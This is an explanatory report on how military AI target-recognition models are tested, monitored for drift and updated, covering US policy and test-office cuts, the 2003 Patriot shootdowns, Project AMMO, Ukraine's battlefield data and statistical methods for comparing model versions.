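On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), a directive for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also makes assurance one of four policy pillars and requires agencies to carry out rigorous security and functionality measures, including testing. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for lawful use.

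The memorandum sets no pass mark, minimum test or rule that a model must wait until someone has tested it. It leaves those details to later documents:

| Document | Who must produce it | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Update of the directive on autonomous weapons | Secretary of War | 3 September |
| Policy on governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director | 3 September |
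| Joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance | Director of National Intelligence, Secretary of War and head of the National Security Agency (NSA) | 3 October |
| Standard methods for testing AI | Secretary of War, through the head of the NSA, and Director of National Intelligence | 3 October |

The last two dates are deadlines for sending drafts to the White House for review. The test methods may remain classified, so a lack of public information would not prove that they weren't written. There appears to be no public announcement that the department met its deadline for the weapons directive.

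Until the update appears, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) remains the policy. It sets guidelines to reduce the chance and consequences of failures in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and requires realistic testing of them. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out, however, that the policy contains no specific testing protocols for AI. Software that only recommends targets may also fall outside the policy's definitions, even though a recommendation can lead to a strike.

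Software development can speed up and still keep its checks, as a recent Pentagon instruction shows. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes the instruction, which has been in force since 8 September 2026. Developers must treat code written by AI as unverified and review it about as rigorously as code written by people. A person must approve changes to functions that affect safety or security, and teams must record which models and versions they used. The instruction governs how developers write software with AI, but it sets no standard for how well a targeting model must perform.

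### Cuts to the operational test office

The administration had already cut the office that independently checks operational testing. A Department of Defense memorandum by Hegseth, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (27 May 2025), limited DOT&E to 30 civilian and 15 military posts and ended contractor support within seven days. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of good weapons, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. In their letter, the lawmakers complain that the department has never given them the analysis behind these claims.

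Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office had 126 authorised civilian posts before the cut, of which 106 were filled. The Washington Times (2025) counted 82 civilians and 12 military staff. These different starting figures partly explain why some accounts describe a cut of about half and others about three-quarters. A fall from 94 people to 45 is 52 percent, while a fall from 126 civilian posts to 30 is 76 percent.

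Some posts came back. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the authorised civilian posts by area:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total of these rows | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The first column adds up to 89, which is 37 fewer than the 126 authorised posts. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office abolished two directorates, including one that dealt with emerging technologies. Their posts may account for the difference. If so, the cut fell especially hard on the part of the office most likely to handle AI.

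The office also oversees fewer programmes. Its list held between 237 and 266 programmes from fiscal 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The number of programmes per authorised civilian post still rose, from about 2.1 to about 3.8 once staffing had recovered to 45. POGO reports a fall from 251 to 152, but it counts only programmes listed for operational testing. Breaking Defense gives 173 as the number before the removals, which conflicts with GAO's figures.

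According to GAO's audit, some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, some because they had merged or been cancelled, and others because the office decided it no longer needed to oversee them. The drop of 92 programmes therefore doesn't mean that 92 weapons went untested, and the armed services still run their own tests. But some removals are hard to explain by finished work. Breaking Defense's *Lawmakers press Pentagon on cuts to oversight of key missile defense programs* (2025) lists several missile-warning programmes among those removed, including a new generation of satellites and an upgraded radar. POGO notes that the office dropped operational testing of the Army's XM7 rifle after its own annual report had found that the rifle and its sight had a low probability of completing a 72-hour mission without a critical failure.

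None of these is a vehicle recogniser or a targeting model, so the list does not directly measure how the cut affected military AI. The office's oversight of the middle tier of acquisition, a route for fielding prototypes quickly, is more relevant. By February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 projects on this route, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more. Staff told the auditors that the services might use the route to avoid operational testing, but did not claim to have seen this happen.

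Remaining staff also said they were assigned programmes outside their expertise. They lost access to test data for about two months when contractor support stopped. GAO concluded that the cuts limit the depth and breadth of oversight, and staff warned of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". Military Times notes that this is a finding of risk, not a confirmed failure. A confirmed failure would take years to become public, if it ever did, so the absence of one after 13 months is weak evidence that the cuts were safe.

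In the introduction to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report*, published in March 2026, acting director Carroll Quade writes that the office has remained objective and independent. He wants to combine contractor, developmental and operational tests, use data from early field use, and build diagnostics into software so that programmes find faults sooner. He also defends statistical test design and says testers need deep and broad expertise. The introduction does not mention that the office lost most of its civilian posts.

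Quade's plan to combine tests could save months, since one well-planned trial can answer both engineers' and soldiers' questions. However, a contractor's test images may have the same gaps as its training images, and an independent office that receives only the scores can't correct for those gaps.

Outsiders can now see less of the office's work. POGO reports that on 30 July 2026 the office removed links to 25 years of annual reports. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, the official reason is that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details into profiles of US weaknesses. The worry is plausible, and better software makes it more so. But the law requires the office to send Congress an unclassified version, and these reports had already been public for years. Adversaries may have copies, so removing the links now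 hinders them less than it hinders an analyst or journalist checking whether a fault was already known.

### Kane and Chaudhry's criticism

Kane and Chaudhry call the old barriers "long overdue for removal" but argue that the department now lacks the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. It is short of machine-learning engineers, computing power, usable data and test methods of its own, and it relies on vendors' benchmarks. Security approval for a system can still take 12 to 18 months. They say the board cannot make up for a lack of capacity by granting waivers.

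They also argue that no existing office can fill the gap. The Responsible AI Office, which took on much of the work, began to build clearer test processes in spring 2026 and then lost staff to a resignation scheme and a return-to-office order. DOT&E had already shrunk. If this is right, shortening tests would do less damage than it seems, because often nobody is available to run longer ones.

Some details of Kane and Chaudhry's article are wrong or overstated. They attribute the one-month deadline for new models to Memorandum 11, but the deadline comes from the January strategy and does not appear in the memorandum's public text. They also write that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance. It does make the Secretary of War, acting through the head of the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence responsible for the test methods. But it does not specify who must test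 each system or stop one that fails, so a narrower version of their criticism holds.

Operators may bypass a model whose weaknesses nobody has mapped, but they may also rely on it too much, as staff at Central Command reportedly did with Maven. The military therefore cannot count on soldiers' caution to make up for a missing test. Testing would help with both problems by showing users where to trust the model.

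The department does not seem to have answered the article directly. The closest thing to a reply is a principle Hegseth stated in November 2025, nine months before the article, when he announced an overhaul of how the Pentagon buys weapons: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Losing money on a prototype that fails on the range is an acquisition risk, and accepting more of that risk can be wise. But a fault that remains in a fielded targeting system is an operational risk. Whether the policy reduces operational risk depends on whether the department finds faults before wide release, which requires the staff it has cut.

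In 2025, after Hegseth ordered the cuts, former officials in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* accepted that a smaller test office could speed up fielding but warned that it would sacrifice independent oversight. The pressure for speed has continued, and in November 2026 Hegseth reissued guidance meant to shorten the approval of weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

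Britain is under the same pressure but sets its deadlines differently. Its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 calls for contracts to be signed within three months for commercial technology that the forces can adopt quickly. The American 30-day deadline runs from a model's public release to its deployment. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024) makes named senior officers responsible for AI in each defence organisation. This makes it clearer who answers for a hurried release, but the published rules do not show how often those officers delay one.

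### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Patriot had no learned model at the time, but its software classified objects and could engage them with little human involvement.

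In *Patriot System Performance* (2005), the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's defence against Iraqi ballistic missiles a substantial success but described three weaknesses. The equipment that identifies friendly aircraft, by sending a coded radio question and waiting for the right reply, performed very poorly. Patriot units had too little information from other radars and headquarters about what was in the air. The system's largely automatic operation, meant for heavy missile attacks, did not suit a war with few enemy missiles and thousands of friendly flights.

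The board found that the first weakness, the poor performance of the identification equipment, had already appeared in many training exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. More tests would only have confirmed a known fault. Nobody was required to repair the equipment or to restrict how batteries operated until it was repaired. The case is therefore much better evidence for requiring action on test results than for longer testing.

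More realistic testing might have helped with the Patriot's automatic mode. A trial with many friendly aircraft and few missiles would have resembled the war better than one built around a mass attack. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were broad and did not reflect the weapons Iraq had. Testers could have checked those criteria against the flight paths of friendly aircraft before the invasion.

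Even a realistic trial would probably not have reproduced the shootdowns. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and the board estimated that the batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. Assuming one million observations, two shootdowns is a rate of 0.0002 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate was lower than that, using trials alone, testers would have needed about 1.5 million observations without a failure. For errors this rare, examining the rules and fixing known weaknesses helps more than adding trials.

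### The drone boats off California

In May 2025, the US Navy tested a group of uncrewed boats off the coast of California. The Wall Street Journal reported in November that more than a dozen of them stopped responding to commands and idled. The boats ran on Lattice, software from the US company Anduril for controlling groups of autonomous machines. They were designed to idle after a failure, but this left boats in the way of other vessels in the exercise. Navy personnel warned afterwards of safety violations and a possible loss of life if the problems continued.

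Anduril replied that such problems are normal in weapons development, that its engineers were making progress, and that the failures did not reveal fundamental flaws in its technology. The first claim is fair, because a programme whose tests never fail is probably not testing hard enough. Nobody was reported hurt, the boats were not in combat, and the trial exposed a serious fault while there was still time to correct it.

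A company's assurance cannot settle whether the flaw was fundamental. Stopping when contact is lost is safe for a boat on an empty stretch of sea, but it could get people killed in a busy channel or under fire. The exercise also carried risk. A simulated loss of contact, or a first trial with three boats, might have revealed the problem more safely, unless it appeared only when many boats shared the same network.

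More testing before that day in May might have spared the Navy an embarrassing and somewhat dangerous exercise, but it isn't clear that it would have prevented harm, because the exercise was itself a test. The value of the exercise depends on what the Navy and Anduril did next. Patriot crews had also seen their identification equipment fail in exercises, and then they took it to war. To avoid repeating that mistake, the Navy would have to test the corrected software with at least as many boats, in the conditions that stopped them, before letting crews rely on it.

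## When should a fielded model be updated, and when left alone?

A model that passed its tests can get worse in the field without anyone changing it, because the data it receives changes. Snow falls, dirt builds up on a camera lens, or the enemy starts to cover trucks with nets. The National Academies note that such changes often happen gradually, and that even an update to a sensor's software can shift the data. Distribution shift that develops over time after fielding is called drift. Retraining the model on recent images can help, but the new version may lose abilities that testers had confirmed in the old one. Delaying an update can be just as harmful, as when the Patriot's corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the strike.

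### Five choices

A force that suspects drift can do more than retrain or wait:

| Choice | When it makes sense | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model | The loss of accuracy is small or unconfirmed | It grows, and nobody notices |
| Restrict its use | The model fails in a known condition, such as snow | Units can't tell when the restriction applies, or ignore it |
| Change the threshold | The mix of vehicles has changed but their appearance has not | Fewer false alarms usually mean more missed vehicles |
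| Retrain | The images have changed, and correctly labelled new ones exist | The new version fails where the old one worked |
| Withdraw the model | People or older tools would do better without it | They can't keep up with the work |

Restricting use is often the best first step because a commander can order it the same day, while developers may need weeks to collect images of snow. Changing the threshold is also quick and easy to undo. In the earlier example of rare targets, 100 of 10,000 objects were military, and the recogniser produced 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones. If a higher threshold lowered the detection rate from 90 to 75 percent and the false-alarm rate from 5 to 1 percent, the analyst would get 75 correct alarms and 99 false ones. Precision would rise from 15 to 43 percent, but the recogniser would miss 25 military vehicles instead of 10.

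In the earlier example of concept shift, where soldiers travel in white delivery vans, changing the threshold does little to fix the model's errors, and retraining can't help until someone finds out which vans carried soldiers. Until then, the force can only restrict the model's use or rely on other intelligence.

### Looking for decay without the right answers

Testers know what each image contains, but people monitoring a model in the field often don't. They may find out weeks later or not at all, so they rely on indirect signs.

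The easiest warning sign to check for is a change in the input. A program can compare the brightness, sharpness or camera angle of this week's images with those from the test without needing labels. It can also track the model's confidence scores. If the average score falls from 0.9 to 0.7, something has probably changed. A steady average is much weaker evidence that the model still works, because a model can keep giving high confidence scores while it fails, as the Air Force's missile detector did.

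Analysts' corrections come closer to measuring the model's mistakes, but the number of corrections also depends on how carefully analysts look. Suppose the model gets 10 percent of labels wrong and analysts correct 40 percent of those errors, or 4 percent of all labels. If the error rate doubles to 20 percent while tired or overly trusting analysts correct only 20 percent of the errors, they still correct 4 percent of all labels. A chart of corrections would stay flat while uncorrected errors rose from 6 to 16 in every 100 labels. Analysts also can't correct the model for missing a vehicle that never appears on their screen.

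Better labels may arrive later, from ground photographs, intercepted messages or the assessment of a strike, but they come from an unrepresentative sample. A force looks closely at the places it attacked and seldom returns to the vehicles it ignored, so delayed labels reveal false alarms more readily than missed targets. Labels that take six weeks to arrive also describe the model's performance six weeks ago, and conditions may have changed since then, for example because snow has fallen.

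A monthly audit of a random sample can show whether a fielded model's accuracy has dropped. People who can't see the model's answers label 200 randomly chosen vehicles from the raw video, including ones the model missed. If the model got 24 wrong, its error rate is probably between 8 and 17 percent. That is precise enough to detect a large drop in accuracy but not a slow decline. Rare classes need a separate sample. If one vehicle in 500 is an ambulance, a random sample of 200 has a two-in-three chance of containing none. Auditors who look at the same video as the model will also make some of the same mistakes.

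### One drift test, step by step

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common way to check whether two sets of numbers come from the same distribution. For the vehicle recogniser, it could work as follows:

1. Engineers choose one quantity to watch, here the average brightness of an image on a scale from 0 to 255.
2. They take 500 images from the operational test as a reference, with only one image per vehicle encounter, since neighbouring video frames are not independent.
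3. Each week, they draw 500 new images from the field in the same way.
4. At every brightness level, a program calculates the share of images in each set that are at or below that level.
5. It finds the largest gap between the two shares, called *D*.
6. It raises an alarm if *D* exceeds a limit that the engineers set in advance.

For two large sets of *n* and *m* images, the limit that gives a 5 percent chance of a false alarm is approximately

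1.36 × √((*n* + *m*) ÷ *nm*).

With 500 images in each set, this is 0.086, or 8.6 percentage points. Here are invented results at five of the levels:

| Brightness | Reference images at or below | New images at or below | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10% | 8% | 2 |
| 100 | 38% | 30% | 8 |
| 140 | 71% | 57% | 14 |
| 180 | 92% | 80% | 12 |
| 220 | 99% | 96% | 3 |

If no other level has a larger gap, *D* is 14 points and the program raises an alarm. The new images are brighter, perhaps because of snow, but a sunny week or a harmless new camera setting could also be the cause. The alarm is a reason to audit labels, but retraining because of the alarm alone would be a mistake.

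A program that runs the test every week with a 5 percent false-alarm rate will raise between two and three false alarms a year on average. If it monitors 20 unrelated quantities, it will raise about one a week, and staff will soon stop reading them. Engineers can divide the 5 percent among the 20 tests, which raises the limit for each to about 11.6 points, but then the program misses more real changes. With very large samples, the program will flag differences too small to matter, because the limit falls below one point when each set has 50,000 images.

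The test also misses some serious changes. If a new kind of camouflage appears in 5 percent of images, the true gap can't be larger than 5 points, however badly the model handles those images, so the program usually won't raise an alert. It will also miss nets that change a truck's outline but not the picture's brightness, and it cannot detect the white vans at all. If engineers replace the reference images every week, the test will miss slow drift too. A shift of 2 points a week never reaches the limit, yet it can add up to 24 points in 12 weeks. Engineers should keep the original test images as a permanent reference.

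Someone also has to decide what to do after an alarm. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* finds that the Pentagon's main route for buying software offers weak or no procedural direction on when to retrain a model and how to manage drift. Each programme office has to work out its own rules, and if it hasn't done so before fielding, it may be arguing about them during an operation.

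### When an update is worth the risk

Suppose an audit finds that the old recogniser now gets 20 percent of vehicles wrong. Developers offer an update. A good update would get 12 percent wrong, but a bad one would get 35 percent wrong. Let *q* be the chance that the update is bad. The expected error after updating is

0.12(1 − *q*) + 0.35*q* = 0.12 + 0.23*q*.

This is below the old model's 0.20 if *q* is less than 0.08 ÷ 0.23, or about 35 percent. If these are the force's only two options and every error does equal harm, it should therefore update even when it is far from sure the new version is better.

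A trial before release changes the answer. Suppose it catches 80 percent of bad updates, in which case the force goes back to the old model, and never rejects a good one. A bad update then leads to an average error of 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.23, and the expected error is

0.12(1 − *q*) + 0.23*q* = 0.12 + 0.11*q*.

Now updating beats keeping the old model if *q* is less than 0.08 ÷ 0.11, or about 73 percent. If the trial also rejected one good update in ten, the limit would fall only slightly, to about 71 percent. Catching bad updates matters far more here than occasionally rejecting a good one.

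A programme can estimate *q* from its past updates, but not exactly. If 3 of its last 20 updates were bad, *q* could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 38 percent. That range includes the 35 percent limit, so this record alone can't justify skipping the trial.

A bad update may make worse mistakes as well as more of them, for example if it starts to confuse ambulances with armoured vehicles. If its errors do twice as much harm on average, the limit drops from 35 to 14 percent without a trial and from 73 to 44 percent with one.

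An update can reduce the total number of errors and still increase the harm. Suppose that, among 100 vehicles, the old model labels 2 civilian vehicles as military and misses 18 military ones. The new model labels 4 civilian vehicles as military and misses 8 military ones, so its error rate is 12 percent instead of 20. If labelling a civilian vehicle as military is more than five times as bad as missing a military one, the force should keep the old model, but an official who sees only the two error rates would choose the new one.

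**The cost of delay.** During a trial, units go on using a model that gets 20 percent wrong. Suppose conditions will stay as they are for ten weeks, and that without a trial nobody would notice a bad update in that time. The force should run the trial only if the chance of a bad update exceeds a certain level, which depends on how long the trial takes:

| Length of trial | Run it if the chance of a bad update is above |
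|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 11% |
| 5 weeks | 23% |
| 8 weeks | 31% |

Programmes therefore have good reason to prepare test images and analysts before they need them, because a two-week trial is worth running in many cases where an eight-week one is not.

The figures also apply only if the old model is safe to restore. If a change in camouflage has pushed its error rate to 40 percent, even the bad update is better, and a trial that restores the old model increases errors. Withdrawing the model might then be the best choice. If analysts working alone get 16 percent wrong, they do better than the old model even when its error rate is 20 percent. An update without a trial beats them only if the chance that the update is bad is below about 17 percent. But analysts alone will get through less video, so the force also has to count the vehicles in the video that nobody would watch.

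### What can go wrong in retraining

Field images best match current conditions, but the old model often produced their labels. Suppose 1,000 ambulances are filmed from a steep angle and the recogniser labels 300 of them as military trucks. Analysts correct 60. If developers use these records for retraining, 240 ambulances go into the training data as military trucks. The new model learns the old mistake, and a test that uses labels from the same records won't reveal it. Similarly, if a program files every image without a detection as "empty ground", retraining will discourage the model from detecting the vehicles it missed before.

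Developers can break this loop by having people label a random sample of images without seeing the model's answers. This labelling is slow, so developers may be tempted to skip it when the programme has promised an update within days.

Retraining can also make a model worse in conditions that the new images leave out, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. If developers train only on last month's summer video, training doesn't penalise mistakes in snow, and the weights that helped with snow may change to fit something else. Keeping the old images in the training data helps, but the new ones can far outnumber them. If developers add 49,000 summer images to a collection of 1,000 that includes 50 snow images, the share of snow images falls from 5 percent to 0.1 percent. The model can then get much worse in snow with hardly any effect on its average score. Developers can prevent this by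 giving the rare images more weight or showing them to the model more often.

The enemy also has some control over the training data. The National Academies warn that when developers retrain a deployed model for new conditions, an adversary can manipulate the data so that the model learns a response that benefits the adversary. Camouflage and decoys can corrupt the data through the camera, without anyone breaking into a computer. An army that parks decoys where drones will film them may teach its opponent's model to mistake real vehicles for decoys, or the reverse. Faster retraining lets such images affect the model sooner and leaves less time to discover the trick. Developers should therefore record where each image came from and when it was taken, so that they can remove a suspicious batch and retrain without it.

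### Central retraining or learning on the device

In central retraining, units send images to a secure data centre, developers train a new version of the model there, and every unit receives the same weights. Testers then have only one version to examine. But the process needs a working connection, and a bad version can reach the whole force.

A drone could instead adjust its own weights during or between missions. It could adapt within minutes while the enemy jams its radio, and the images would never have to leave it. But the force would no longer have one model to test. The 299 failure-free trials calculated earlier support a claim about only one version. If 200 drones each learned something different, supporting the same claim for each would take 59,800 trials, and the results would no longer apply once the drones learned again. A drone in flight also has few reliable labels, so it would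 learn largely from its own guesses, and an enemy could arrange what it sees.

A force can compromise between a fixed model and unrestricted learning on the device. In federated learning, devices train locally and send back changes to the weights instead of images, and a central server combines them into one model that testers can examine before release. A force can also let the device adjust only a few settings, such as brightness correction, within tested limits. For a system that proposes or attacks targets, unrestricted learning on the device is very hard to justify at present, because nobody could say which model had passed the tests.

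Public descriptions often leave unclear where a model is retrained. Naval Today's *US Navy trials Lockheed Martin's AI-powered sub hunter* (2026) reports that Lockheed Martin and the Navy demonstrated a "rapidly retrainable" sonar system during RIMPAC, a large Pacific exercise. That phrase could describe retraining in the field or elsewhere, and the two would need very different tests.

### Project AMMO

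The best-documented effort to speed up military model updates is for underwater drones that search for mines. The drones scan the seabed with sonar, and a model picks out shapes that might be mines, which sailors used to do by reviewing the footage. The data the model receives in the field often differs from its training data, a problem called distribution shift. An official told Bloomberg in 2024 that the bottom of the Red Sea looks different from the bottom off Hawaii, and that a model also has to adapt to changes in enemy tactics.

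In 2022, the US Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military, started Project AMMO to improve the models that recognize threats in drones' sonar data. Verdict reports concerns that the models were inaccurate and slow to adapt. Five companies supplied tools to track, change and redeploy the models, which other contractors built. During an exercise in autumn 2023, staff collected sonar data, trained new models on a wider range of threats and sent them to the drones' operators. The tools cut the time to update the models by 97 percent, according to an ExecutiveBiz report on DIU's announcement.

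The other official figures are consistent with this. The Marine Corps major who led the project told Bloomberg that deploying a model used to take six months and now took less than a week. Three percent of six months is about five and a half days. Another DIU official said that mine searches took half as long, and that missions needed 10 fewer sailors and were two days shorter.

Much of the time saved seems to have come from removing delays unrelated to training. Crews previously had to take a drone out of the water to change its model, but they can now send the new version remotely when the drone surfaces. *Mean time to effect* (2026), a blog post by Domino Data Lab, the project's main software supplier, adds that updates used to depend on the hardware maintenance schedule. Removing that kind of delay does not make updates less safe. Domino also claims that retraining itself fell from 12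 months to 6 days. That is a larger reduction than the officials reported, and the company is the only source for it.

These figures are strong evidence that the Navy can update models quickly, but almost no evidence about how often it should, because none of them measures accuracy. A new model could reach a drone in six days and still miss more mines than the old one, and a search that takes half the time is an improvement only if it finds at least as many. The published results don't include detection or false-alarm rates before and after an update, and they don't show how much of the six days went to testing.

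The Navy has nonetheless expanded the project. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported that the work would extend beyond mines. In April 2026, the Navy awarded Domino a further contract worth up to $99.7 million. In Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options to counter Iranian mines* (2026), a company executive said that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready to find Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz "in a week rather than a year". The software might be ready that quickly, but developers would still need sonar images of Iranian mines, preferably on a similar seabed, and a faster pipeline can't supply those if nobody has them.

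The platform monitors how well the models perform in the field and identifies failures, so the Navy has a way to learn that an update went wrong. Mine hunting suits this monitoring better than air strikes do, since a crew can often send a diver or another drone to inspect a suspicious object. But a mine that the models miss may go undetected until a ship encounters it.

The Navy now wants the whole service to work faster. Its AI strategy of July 2026 makes "mean time to effect", the average time from collecting data to achieving a result in an operation, the main measure of performance. GovCIO Media's *Navy CTO* quotes the strategy's argument that in a long war "the force that learns and adapts faster will dominate its enemy." This is plausible if each change is an improvement. The decision example is a reason for caution, because a force that releases bad updates quickly also does harm quickly,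 and the average time would not show that harm.

### Ukraine's battlefield data

Ukraine has plenty of military training data, which are usually scarce. Its drones film Russian vehicles every day, and the footage goes into DELTA, the armed forces' system for sharing battlefield information. According to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026), the defence minister announced on 12 March 2026 that allies could use the data to train AI for drones. Companies train their models on a controlled platform and do not get direct access to sensitive databases. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data* that the data come from tens of thousands of combat flights and are continuously updated.

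The platform, Avengers Labs, holds 5 million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and aircraft, according to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models on the Avengers Labs platform*. A detection system trained on these frames processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month, and the ministry says it detects 70 percent of enemy targets in real time, by day and night.

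That is an unusually specific claim for a system in wartime use, but the ministry gives neither a false-alarm rate nor its test method. Without the false-alarm rate, a user can't tell how many of the system's alarms are correct. If the footage shows 1,000 real targets and the system detects 700, then 87.5 percent of its alarms would be correct with 100 false alarms, but only 25 percent with 2,100. Both cases fit the ministry's figure. "All enemy targets" can also mean only those that someone eventually found, in which case vehicles that both the software and the analysts missed don't lower the score. *Ukrainian Armed Forces identify 12,000 targets weekly using AI* (Vialko) reports an earlier ministry figure of 12,000 targets detected a week, but that measures how much the system is used, not how accurate it is.

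Fresh data should help Ukraine keep up with new camouflage and vehicles, which is an advantage over an army that retrains once a year. But the ministry has not published a comparison of a model before and after retraining, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The five million frames may also come from far fewer separate encounters.

Ukraine's data are now spreading to users who may operate in different conditions. Britain signed an agreement on 24 August 2026 for access to Avengers Labs, which draws on thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle-winning technology*. Rozouvan (2026), in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, cites a defence source who said Britain was considering the data for decision support as well as target identification. A British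 unit facing Russian vehicles in the Baltic states would probably benefit a lot, but the data would be much less representative of a desert operation against another army. Sharing also means that a labelling error or a successful Russian deception in the common data could affect the models of many companies and several armed forces.

Ukraine wants computer vision and AI on every drone at the front as soon as possible, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom to train AI models*. In one common use, an operator picks the target and the drone guides itself for the last part of the flight. In another, the drone enters an assigned area, detects a target by itself and acts on it. When no operator confirms the target, there are no corrections to count, so Ukraine would depend more on audits and on video that survives the attack to find out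 whether a model has begun to fail.

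## How can an updated model be checked before it replaces the old one?

An updated model can score higher on average than the old one on the same test images and still mislabel vehicles that the old one labelled correctly. Those may be the vehicles that matter most, so a force has to check more than the average score before units rely on the new version.

### Comparing two versions case by case

Suppose testers run both versions of the vehicle recogniser on the same 1,000 vehicles. The old version labels 890 correctly and the new one 910. Sorting the vehicles by which version got them right shows how the 20 extra successes came about:

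| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 850 | 40 | 890 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 50 | 110 |
| Total | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |

The update fixes 60 errors and introduces 40 new ones. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only these 100 vehicles, because the other 900 don't help to decide which version is better. If the versions were equally accurate, a fix and a new error would be equally likely. The test measures how far the results depart from an even split:

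(60 − 40)² ÷ (60 + 40) = 4.0.

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.046, just under the conventional limit of 0.05, but an exact calculation gives 0.057, so the evidence for an improvement is borderline. The true gain could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about 4 percentage points. Testing both versions on the same vehicles still helps a lot, because the same totals from two separate sets of 1,000 vehicles would give a p-value of about 0.14.

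McNemar's test treats all errors alike. Suppose the test set contains 50 ambulances, and 30 of the 40 new errors are ambulances:

| | Number | Old version right | New version right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulances | 50 | 45 (90%) | 15 (30%) |
| Other vehicles | 950 | 845 (89%) | 895 (94%) |
| All vehicles | 1,000 | 890 (89%) | 910 (91%) |

The totals are the same as before, but nobody should release this version to units that might meet ambulances. If mislabelling an ambulance does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as another error, the update increases total harm. The problem would be even harder to see in average field accuracy than in the test, because if one vehicle in 500 is an ambulance, the average would rise from 89 to 94 percent.

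A fall from 45 correct ambulances to 15 is easy to see, but smaller losses are not. If an update misidentifies five ambulances that the old version got right and corrects none of the old version's errors, the exact p-value is 0.06, and a tester who only looks for significant results would report no regression. A safer test sets a limit on new errors in advance and requires evidence that the update stays below it, which takes many cases. Even if all 45 ambulances stay correct, testers can only claim, at 95 percent confidence, that the update misidentifies fewer than about 6.4 percent of the ambulances the old version got right.

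### Why updates break things that worked

Two versions can make different mistakes even if developers train both on the same data, because training usually starts from random weights and uses the examples in random order. If the two recognisers' errors were unrelated, with the old version right 89 percent of the time and the new one wrong 9 percent, there would be about 80 regressions in 1,000 cases. The example has only 40 because hard images tend to be hard for both.

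*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan et al., 2021) called such cases "negative flips" and proposed training methods to reduce them in image classifiers. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff et al., 2024) found them in language models adapted to particular tasks. When the underlying model changed, some answers that had been right became wrong, even though the adaptation procedure stayed the same. The paper's method reduced negative flips by up to 40 percent in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, two generations of Meta's language model, but many remained. None of this work measured negative flips on military targets.

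An update can also make people worse at using a model, because what they learned about the old version may no longer be true. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019), participants repeatedly decided whether to accept an AI system's advice and learned from feedback where it tended to fail. The researchers then replaced the system with a more accurate one. When the new system made errors where participants had learned to trust the old one, the team's performance fell.

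The vehicle recogniser shows how this can happen. Suppose the old version is excellent by day and poor at night. Analysts learn to check its night labels closely, where they catch 70 percent of errors, and to accept most day labels, where they catch 10 percent. The new version is about equally good at both times. For 500 vehicles by day and 500 at night:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
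| Model errors by day | 10 | 50 |
| Model errors at night | 100 | 40 |
| Errors left after review, day | 9 | 45 |
| Errors left after review, night | 30 | 12 |
| All errors left | 39 | 57 |

The updated model makes 20 fewer mistakes than the old one, but analysts miss 18 more. Telling them about the change helps only a little. Even if they moved their close checking from night to day, 51 errors would remain, because the old model made most of its mistakes where analysts knew to look.

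Bansal and colleagues proposed changing the training so that it penalises new mistakes more heavily:

training loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right.

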